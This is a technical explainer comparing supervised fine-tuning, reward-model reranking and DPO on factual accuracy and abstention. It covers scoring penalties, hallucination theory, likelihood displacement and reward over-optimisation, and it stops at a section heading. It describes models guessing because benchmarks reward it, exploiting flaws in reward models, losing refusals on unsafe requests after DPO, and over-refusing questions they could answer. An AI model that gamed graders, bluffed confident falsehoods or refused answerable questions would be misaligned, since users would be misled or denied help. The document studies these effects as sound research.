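# Supervised Fine-Tuning, Reward-Model Reranking and DPO Compared on Factual Accuracy and Abstention

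## The three methods and how accuracy, abstention and hallucination are scored

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a large body of writing. It sometimes produces plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates, when "I don't know" would have been a better reply.

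Developers have several ways to make an existing model answer correctly or admit ignorance more often. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example answers. Best-of-n reranking leaves the model unchanged, samples several answers to each question, and returns the one that a second model, called a reward model, scores highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The three methods are hard to rank because a method can increase the number of correct answers and the number of false ones at the same time.

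### One question through the three methods

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test set that includes the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. A model asked this question ten times might name Sugeno three times, name somebody else six times and reply "I don't know" once.

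For SFT, the developer needs a list of questions with one target answer each, here "Michio Sugeno". Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the target more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with preference training, which works on whole responses and, unlike SFT, also gives the model examples of what to avoid. When a user later asks the question, the trained model generates a single answer, using the same amount of computation as before training.

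The difficult decision in SFT is what target to write when the model does not know the fact. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to every training question and made "I don't know" the target where none was correct. Procedures of this kind sort questions into known and unknown by how often the model's sampled answers are correct, and the result depends on the cut-off. The award question counts as known under the TruthRL rule, although the imagined model gets it wrong more often than right, and would count as unknown under a stricter one. Targets can come from people, other models, retrieved documents, or the model under training, in which case they are called self-generated data.

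Best-of-n reranking needs a reward model, which usually learns from pairs of answers to the same question. A person or another model marks the better answer in each pair, for example preferring "Michio Sugeno" or "I don't know" to a wrong name. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and it is trained to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a single reward, such as 4.1, can't be read as the probability that the answer is true.

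When the user asks about the award, the answering model samples n answers, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the top one. With n = 4, Sugeno's name would turn up somewhere in the batch about 76% of the time, against 30% for a single sample. Whether the user sees it depends on the reward model, which may put a wrong name first. Nor can reranking return an answer that is not in the batch. If the model never produces "I don't know", the system never abstains, however highly the reward model would have scored an abstention. The answering model's weights stay as they were, and the price is n generations per question instead of one. (A developer can also fine-tune the model on the winning answers. Lambert calls that rejection sampling, and it is a form of SFT.)

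DPO uses the same sort of pairs but no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a training procedure that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. A setting called β controls how far the trained model may move from the reference model. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get the most weight. Once trained, a DPO model generates one answer per question, as an SFT model does. The paper uses an SFT model as the reference whenever one is available, so a study that compares "DPO" with "SFT" may be comparing SFT followed by DPO with SFT alone.

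### Correct, abstained, wrong

Wei and colleagues grade replies to SimpleQA's short factual questions as correct, wrong or not attempted. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is wrong if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. A reply that does neither, such as "I don't know", is an abstention and counts as not attempted. *KARL* (2026), a study of training models to abstain, denotes the rates of correct replies, abstentions and wrong replies as T, U and F. Because T + U + F = 1, two of the rates can vary independently, so ranking models by a single number requires deciding how much each outcome is worth.

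Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, does not distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly, abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. Its accuracy was slightly higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

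The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that get a false answer, but the term has other definitions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right. On that definition, the same replies would give gpt-5-thinking-mini a rate of 33% (26 out of 78) and o4-mini a rate of 99% (75 out of 76).

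A common way to combine the outcomes is a weighted score:

score = correct − λ × wrong

Abstentions score zero, and λ is the number of correct answers needed to offset one wrong answer. With λ = 0, the score is plain accuracy.

The penalty λ determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If its best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is p − λ(1 − p). Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 the threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The threshold rises to 50% at λ = 1, 75% at λ = 3 and 90% at λ = 9. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses these four penalties. Its 2025 preprint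 lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the preprint's formula gives 3.

An invented example shows what this does to a ranking. Model A and Model B each answer 100 questions.

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 8 | 28 | 64 | 36 | −20 |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Model A has higher accuracy and still scores higher at λ = 1, but it scores much lower at λ = 3. The two models score the same at λ = 24/18, or about 1.33. Model A attempts 42 more questions, with 24 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones, so its success rate on the extra answers is 57%. That equals the threshold at λ = 1.33, so the extra answers are worth having for anyone whose threshold is lower. In the OpenAI pair, o4-mini has two more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores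 higher at any λ above roughly 0.04.

Reversals like this also occur when researchers test a remedy for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 at λ = 0 and raised it from 0.05 to 0.28 at λ = 1. The other three models' scores moved in the same directions. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, GPT-5 without the remedy scored 0.18 at λ = 1, up from 0.05. Because instructions alone can change how often a model abstains, a comparison of training methods is only fair if every model gets the same instructions.

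No single λ is correct in general, because a wrong answer about a lift's capacity does more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz. Jackson and colleagues set λ = 1 for their benchmark's index, and Wei and colleagues do the same for the default score in *TruthRL*. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would score 0 on their index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

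SimpleQA's F-score has no explicit λ, but it implies one. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it rewards guessing whenever the model is at least 50% sure, but the break-even point is lower than that. The F-score equals 2 × correct divided by (questions attempted + all questions), so one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 30% gains from guesses that are only 16% likely to be right.

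The threshold rule also describes only the model's incentive. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use a rescaled version of the same score in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* and note that it does not ensure the model knows its true probability of success. A model that is 60% accurate when its confidence is 90% will answer too often at λ = 3 even if it follows the rule exactly.

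### Better percentages without more knowledge

Accuracy on attempted questions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model did not abstain on. It is easy to misread because it can rise when the model abstains more, even if the model has learned no new facts. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 20% chance on each of another 50. If it answers all 100, it gets 50 right on average, and its accuracy on attempted questions is 50%. If it abstains on the harder 50, its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 80%, but it gets only 40 right.

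Real training can produce the same pattern. In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer "I don't know" to unknown questions. Averaged over four question sets and without access to documents, correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8% and wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27% to 46%, even though the model gave fewer than half as many correct answers. At λ = 1 the score improved from −38.7 to −1.5, but abstaining on every question would have scored higher, at 0.

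Much of that loss looks like over-refusal, meaning abstention on questions the model could have answered correctly. Abstention on an unknown question is justified, and some studies report a truthful rate, which is the share of all questions that the model either answered correctly or justifiably abstained on. This measure gives a justified abstention the same credit as a correct answer, so a model that knew nothing and always abstained would score 100%. It gives no credit for over-refusal or a false answer. It also depends on where the researchers drew the line between known and unknown questions.

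Accuracy on attempted questions should be reported with the share of questions attempted, which Terven and colleagues call coverage. They trained a separate selector to decide which of a fixed model's answers to release. Compared with a simpler confidence filter, the selector raised coverage on the TriviaQA question set from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. This is an improvement in choosing when to answer, and no choice of λ reverses it, because correct answers rose while wrong answers fell from about 4.6% of all questions to 4.5%.

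### Abstention is not safety refusal

A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may know the answer perfectly well. That is a safety refusal: the model declines because the request is judged harmful. Abstention means declining because the model does not know or because the question has no definite answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, separate uncertainty from refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright, and list six situations that call for abstention:

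- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the model's information may be out of date
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

In one of their examples, a dog owner asks how much Prednisone to give at 5mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply would be to ask for the weight.

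Refusing out of caution and declining to answer out of ignorance can look identical to a grader. "I can't help with that" neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it, so it would count as "not attempted" under SimpleQA's rules, whatever the cause. A model that became more cautious about harmful requests and applied that caution to harmless trivia could therefore appear more honest about its ignorance.

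### Short answers, long answers and three benchmarks

The three outcomes suit a question with one short answer better than a biography. A long reply may contain dozens of claims, and if each of 20 claims has an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole reply is free of error only 36% of the time. Calling every imperfect biography "wrong" would hide how much of it was correct, so researchers usually split long answers into separate claims and check each one with imperfect automatic checkers. A model can also abstain on part of a long answer, leaving out a doubtful date and keeping the rest. Length also affects the results. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, models that did more reasoning wrote longer answers with more claims, which left more room for error. When Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA, they left open whether a gain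 on short answers carries over to long ones.

SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to television, each with a single answer. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses got it wrong. TriviaQA is an older collection of general-knowledge questions, and graders often mark replies by matching them to a list of accepted answers. *HalluLens* (2025) describes TriviaQA as saturated, meaning too easy to separate the strongest models. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. It poses a particular problem for methods that judge knowledge by sampling, because a model can give the same popular falsehood every time, so agreement among its answers does not show that they are true.

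## What theory predicts about guessing and abstaining

All three methods start from a pretrained model, and there are statistical reasons to expect such a model to guess. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Kalai and colleagues use a weak form of this matching, which they call calibration. If we group together all the statements to which the model gives more than some fixed probability, a calibrated model generates statements from that group about as often as they occur in the training text. If it did not, scaling all the probabilities in the group up or down would lower the loss, so ordinary training tends to remove the mismatch.

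Calibration becomes a problem when facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can only spread its probability over 365 possibilities. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a good text predictor should produce false statements of this kind even if its training text contains no errors. The 2025 paper extends the proof to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know".

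The proof compares generating statements with the simpler task of sorting them into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above a cut-off. If the model is calibrated and false statements far outnumber true ones, its rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes. Kalai and colleagues derive from this a rule of thumb that, for facts with no pattern, the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

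This bound applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Training after pretraining can trade some calibration for fewer false statements, and the three methods do so in different ways.

### Supervised fine-tuning reproduces its targets

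SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss and applies it to chosen answers. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. The loss on one example is

SFT loss = −log π(y|x)

and because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the loss is a sum over tokens. If the model gives "Michio Sugeno" a probability of 30% on the award question, the loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20. It is 1.20 whether the other 70% sits on false names or on "I don't know". When the target is an answer, then, SFT has no term that treats an abstention as better than a falsehood.

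Fine-tuning on true answers can teach a model to guess. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on birthdays it has never seen, always with the true date as the target. The model can memorise those dates, but the only general pattern it can learn from them is to answer questions about obscure birthdays with a date. For a new obscure person, the prediction with the lowest expected loss assigns about 0.27% probability to each date and none to "I don't know".

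Now suppose the developer replaces a random 20% of those targets with "I don't know". The best prediction for a new obscure person becomes 20% on that sentence and about 0.22% on each date. A model that samples from these probabilities abstains one time in five. Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. If dates begin with the month, each month has a probability of about 7% as the first word, against 20% for "I", so the model abstains every time. Greedy decoding can therefore choose a fixed sentence even when answers hold 80% of the probability, because that 80% is spread over many dates.

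The effect depends on wording. If every answer began "She was born on", the word "She" would have 80% of the probability and greedy decoding would produce a date. If the training data contained ten abstentions with different first words, each of those words would have a probability of 2%, less than any month. Two SFT models trained on the same judgements about what is known can thus abstain at very different rates. The same model can also abstain often under greedy decoding and guess often under sampling. This complicates comparisons with best-of-n reranking, which requires sampling.

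SFT also lowers the probability of a particular false answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of the target, since probabilities sum to one. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, analysed a simplified case with two possible answers. Under SFT, the speed at which the bad answer loses probability is roughly proportional to the square of that probability, so it falls about 90 times more slowly at 1% than at 10%. Under DPO, it falls about 9 times more slowly, apart from the effect of a weight that also shrinks as training proceeds. On this analysis, DPO should be better at removing a false answer that is already uncommon.

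### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO begins from a different goal. Suppose a reward function r(x, y) gives a number to each answer. The aim is a model that earns high reward without moving far from the reference model, π_ref:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(π/π_ref), and it is zero only if the two models are identical. A larger β penalizes movement away from the reference model more heavily.

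This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities sum to one. This solution is right because the goal can be rewritten in terms of π* as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the new model π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

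Suppose the reference model answers correctly 30% of the time, abstains 20% and answers wrongly 50%, and the rewards for these outcomes are 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, the formula gives 68% correct answers, 17% abstentions and 15% wrong answers. With β = 0.5, it gives 89%, 8% and 3%. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum covers every possible text. DPO avoids the problem by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

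r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and because both answers respond to the same question, Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains, for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, is

m = log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x))

DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−βm))

The margin, m, is how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one since training began. At the start, m is zero and the loss is 0.69. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a mapping between language models and reward functions, since comparing any model with its reference gives an implied reward for every answer. Many researchers have proposed changes to the loss, but *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found none of 20 variants significantly better than the original on school arithmetic.

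Unlike an SFT target, a preference pair can directly rank "I don't know" above a false name, but it can't show how much better "I don't know" is. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in a group and answers them correctly with probability p. A developer makes one pair per question, ranking the answer above "I don't know" when it is right and below when it is wrong. The reward gap between the answer and "I don't know" that best fits these pairs is log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 50%. The pairs therefore imply a penalty of λ = 1 for a wrong answer. To get the 75% threshold that goes with λ = 3, the developer would have to triple the weight of every pair that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

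β determines how strongly the model responds to the gap. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of answering rather than abstaining by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, for a group on which the model is right 60% of the time. They fall by the same factor for a group on which it is right 40% of the time. In principle, DPO with a small β therefore comes close to the ideal threshold rule, provided the model can tell the two groups apart.

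If the pairs never contradict each other, there is no such balance point, and Xu and colleagues show that the DPO margin keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time. When a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the margin settles at log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which is about 29 for 5% wrong labels and β = 0.1. Because the margin is a difference of logarithms, 29 means that the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one by a factor of trillions. The model can therefore all but eliminate one of the two even when the margin stops growing.

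### When both answers in a pair become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and that margin can widen while both answers lose probability. In a hypothetical case using the award question, training the model to prefer "Michio Sugeno" to one particular wrong name could make both names less likely.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
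| Michio Sugeno (preferred) | 30% | 15% |
| The rejected name | 20% | 1% |
| Other false names | 40% | 74% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 10% |

Training has made Sugeno's name 15 times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.5 times. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58, so training has succeeded by this measure. But the model now gives the correct answer half as often, and its hallucination rate has risen from 60% to 75%.

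Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens in very simple conditions. They used DPO to train three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one question at a time, with one-word answers. At its lowest, the preferred word's probability had fallen by 21 to 96 percentage points, averaged over ten questions for each pair of words. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

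The explanation lies in the vectors a model uses to represent words. A DPO step on a one-word pair moves the model in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word's meaning, and any other word whose vector points in that direction gains probability. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations. On two standard preference data sets, pairs with higher scores produced larger drops in the preferred answer's probability, while simpler measures, such as the number of edits between the two texts, did not predict the drops.

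In their most practical test, they had two chat models generate pairs of replies to unsafe requests and trained each model to prefer refusals. In over 70% of cases both replies were already refusals, so the two were very similar. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less than the filtering did. The SFT term works because it depends on the preferred answer's own probability. In the table above, the SFT loss on Sugeno's name rises from 1.20 to 1.90 as the name becomes less probable.

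Razin and colleagues did not test factual questions, but their theory implies that some preference pairs carry more risk than others. Two answers that differ only in a surname are close to the "No" and "Never" case, so pairing a right name with a wrong one is riskier than pairing a name with an abstention. Pairs that prefer "I don't know" to a long false paragraph may also be risky, because pairs with high similarity scores often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one. Displacement is often harmless, since the probability may go to a paraphrase of the preferred answer, and DPO has a good record in general instruction-following. The two-answer analysis by Xu and colleagues can't show how often displacement does harm, because with only two possible answers, any probability one loses must go to the other.

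### What best-of-n reranking can gain

Reranking has no training loss for the answering model, so its theory is mostly about sampling. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sampled answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. No reranker's accuracy can exceed this, because a reranker can only choose among the sampled answers. With n = 10, the limit is 97% for p = 30%, 40% for p = 5% and 10% for p = 1%.

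The model in the earlier example answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 50% of the time and abstains 20% of the time. Suppose n = 10 and a perfect scorer ranks correct answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last. The system then returns a correct answer if at least one of the ten samples is correct, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7^10, or 97.2%. It returns a wrong answer only if all ten are wrong, which has a probability of 0.5^10, or 0.1%. It abstains the remaining 2.7% of the time.

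Two other scorers, neither of which can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, abstain at very different rates on the same ten samples. A scorer that ranks abstentions first will abstain whenever the batch contains one, which happens 89.3% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). A scorer that ranks any answer above an abstention almost never abstains.

| How the scorer ranks answers | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 |
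|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer, one sample | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | −20.0 |
| Correct, then abstention, then wrong | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 97.1 |
| Abstention first, right and wrong alike | 4.0% | 89.3% | 6.7% | −2.7 |
| Any answer first, right and wrong alike | 37.5% | 0.0% | 62.5% | −25.0 |

In the last row, accuracy rises by 7.5 points simply because there are no abstentions. In the row above it, wrong answers fall from 50% to 6.7%. Neither change requires any ability to recognise a correct answer, and accuracy on attempted questions is 37.5% in both rows, the same as for a single sample. That measure is therefore a good check on whether a reranker has recognised correct answers to a given question or has only changed how often the system answers.

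The 97.2% also assumes that the model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly. A 30% average over a whole test set could instead mean that the model always answers 30% of the questions correctly and never the rest, in which case reranking gains nothing. If it is right 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the other half, ten samples contain a correct answer for about 50% of questions. Estimating the possible gain therefore requires the success rate for each question.

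KL divergence gives a way to compare how far reranking and DPO move from the original model. For best-of-n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100. The formula follows from looking at an answer's rank. An answer that scores higher than a fraction u of all samples becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the result. It is exact if no two answers tie. Ties reduce it, and for the perfect scorer above, which gives the same score to all answers of one kind, the divergence is only 1.08. The same factor can never exceed n, so ten samples make no answer more than ten times as likely. DPO has no comparable cap, and its β penalises movement on average without limiting the change to any single answer.

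### Over-optimising an imperfect scorer

A reward model is, in Lambert's description, "at best a proxy objective", so selecting harder for high scores can eventually make answers worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Even a small flaw in the reward model can cause this. Suppose it ranks answers perfectly except that it places one type of false answer, such as those with an invented citation, above everything else, and that this type makes up 2% of the language model's samples. If the system returns the highest-scoring of n samples, its answer is correct with probability 0.98^n − 0.68^n. That rises from 30% at n = 1 to about 81% at n = 8, then falls to 13% at n = 100, because a batch of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one of the flawed answers.

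Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on its judgements. As n grew, the small model's score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score for best-of-n followed d(a − bd), where a and b depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = a/(2b), and larger reward models and more training data moved it to a higher d. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so d is 1.2 at n = 10 and only 2.4 at n = 1,000. Best-of-n therefore approaches its peak slowly, but the location of that peak for factual questions has to be measured.

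Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the problem can occur even when the reward model is accurate on average over the answering model's samples. The reward model can still have large errors on rare samples, and a large n makes those samples likely to appear. They proposed a selection rule that discounts answers whose high score depends on such rare samples, and showed that its guarantee, unlike that of best-of-n, does not deteriorate as n increases.

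DPO has no separate scorer to exploit, but it learns from the same imperfect judgements. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked how over-optimisation would appear in DPO, and suggested that a slight decline late in one of their training runs might be an example. If n is too large in reranking, a developer can simply reduce it, whereas correcting an overtrained DPO model requires an earlier copy or a new training run.

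### Abstaining when the best score is low

A reranker can abstain even if the model never does. The developer sets a threshold, which is harder to choose than it looks, and the system returns "I don't know" whenever the top score falls below it.

The top score is the maximum of n scores, so a false answer is more likely to pass a fixed threshold as n grows. If the model knows nothing about a question and produces ten different false names, and the scorer lets 5% of false names through, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With 100 names it is over 99%. The threshold therefore has to rise with n.

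Bradley–Terry training compares only answers to the same question. The loss doesn't force a score of 3 to mean the same thing for a chemistry question as for a football question, so a single threshold may cause the system to abstain on one subject and guess on another.

A simple remedy is to add "I don't know" to every batch as a candidate and use its score as the threshold, so that the system compares only scores for the same question. Suppose the reward model is well calibrated and learned from judges who ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers. Then an answer that scores the same as "I don't know" is 50% likely to be right. For a penalty λ, the system should answer only if the answer's score exceeds that of "I don't know" by more than log λ, which is 1.10 for λ = 3 and 2.20 for λ = 9. The developer can change this margin after training without retraining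 either model. Neither SFT nor DPO offers an equally direct control, since both build their threshold into the weights.

All of this requires a scorer that scores abstentions correctly. According to Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, reward models trained on general preferences often fail to judge when a model should abstain for lack of evidence. They also warn that using a language model's own log-probability as the score introduces a bias. The log-probability is summed over tokens and becomes more negative with each one, so it favours short replies such as "I don't know".

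### Is checking a fact easier than recalling it?

Reward-model training and DPO can use the same preference pairs, and the mapping described by Rafailov and colleagues turns any language model into a reward function and back. A separate reward model therefore adds no information to the data, yet training against one often beats training directly on the pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because checking is often simpler than generating. A rule that recognises good answers may be easier to learn from limited data than a rule that produces them, and training against a reward model takes advantage of this by learning the simpler rule first. In the paper's summarisation experiments, the advantage disappeared when the summaries were only two words long, so that writing one was about as simple as judging it.

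Their argument concerns reinforcement learning, but it also applies to reranking, which relies on the same kind of reward model. It fits mathematics well, since checking a proposed solution to an equation takes one substitution, while finding it may take many steps. It fits the award question much less well, because the answer is only two words long and no calculation can confirm it. A reward model can score that answer reliably only if its training taught it who won, and if it comes from the same pretraining as the answering model, it probably lacks the same facts. The inequality from Kalai and colleagues is consistent with this. It makes generating true statements at least as hard as sorting them from false ones, but for a birthday that never appeared in the training text, sorting is also little better than chance.

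A reward model may still have some advantage, because a candidate answer is itself a clue. Kalai and colleagues list the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", among the known causes of hallucination. A model may be trained on a biography of Sugeno that mentions the award, yet be unable to produce his name when asked who won it. A reward model is given the name, so it can work in the easier direction, from the name to the award. It can also reject candidates on general grounds, such as a supposed winner having died in 1995. A larger reward model, or one with access to documents, has a more obvious advantage, but a study that uses one measures the effect of extra knowledge along with that of the method.

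A reward model can learn which kinds of questions usually get wrong answers without learning the right answers. For example, it can learn that guesses about who won minor awards are usually wrong without learning who won any of them. That is enough to rank "I don't know" above a guess on such questions, but it doesn't help to choose between two names. For recalled facts, theory therefore gives more reason to expect reranking to reduce false answers than to find many more correct ones.

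### Does right-or-wrong grading keep models guessing?

Developers can use any of the three methods to reward abstention, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they have had little reason to do so. Right-or-wrong grading is the weighted score with λ = 0, under which abstaining is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 used this grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may still score below an answer with errors. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that guesses. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues add that developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so the pressure to guess extends well beyond the final test.

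By this argument, an SFT developer who keeps whichever version has the highest accuracy will tend to keep the one trained on fewer "I don't know" targets. A DPO developer who builds pairs from right-or-wrong grades gets pairs that rank correct answers above falsehoods and abstentions, but none that rank an abstention above a falsehood, because both score zero. A reward model trained to predict the grade gives every guess a small positive score and every abstention zero. If it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, reranking produces the result in the last row of the reranking table, with 62.5% wrong answers.

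One objection is that the link from benchmarks to behaviour is indirect. No benchmark score appears in the SFT or DPO loss, and a developer can train on abstentions while reporting accuracy. The proof shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from test scores. To find that out, researchers would need to develop similar models under different grading rules and compare them. Developers also face other pressures. OpenAI's guidelines, which the 2026 paper cites, rank abstaining above answering wrongly, although they attach no numbers to the ranking.

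Changing the grading would not remove every cause of guessing. The 2025 paper's review of earlier work also mentions overconfidence, randomness in decoding and facts that are rare in the training text. Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, as the paper proposes, gives a model a reason to use information about its own reliability but does not supply that information. Kalai and colleagues also concede that correct, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and some errors are much worse than others.

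Another dispute is about whether hallucination is avoidable. Kalai and colleagues say a model can avoid it by abstaining. Other theorists whose work they review, among them Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, as well as Kleinberg and Mullainathan, have proved that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The two positions are compatible, because a model can avoid false statements by saying less, but some of what it leaves out will be true.

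## A direct comparison of all three methods on the same "I don't know" data

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (January 2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues tested SFT, best-of-n reranking and DPO with the same questions and labels on Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Current models are far stronger, so the paper's percentages are out of date. The comparison is still useful because the three methods started from the same model and learned from nearly the same data, and because their ranking changed on a second set of questions.

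### Ten samples per question

Cheng and colleagues had the model answer each TriviaQA question ten times with random sampling. They marked a reply correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. A question counted as known only if all ten replies were correct, and its training target was one of those replies. Every other question counted as unknown, and its target was a fixed sentence calling the question "beyond the scope of my knowledge". Requiring ten correct replies is far stricter than the rule in *TruthRL*, and the award question from the earlier example would count as unknown here.

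The training set had about 78,900 questions, and the researchers kept another 8,763 to choose between versions of a model. The test set had 11,313 questions, of which 45.05% were known and 54.95% unknown.

### What each method learned from

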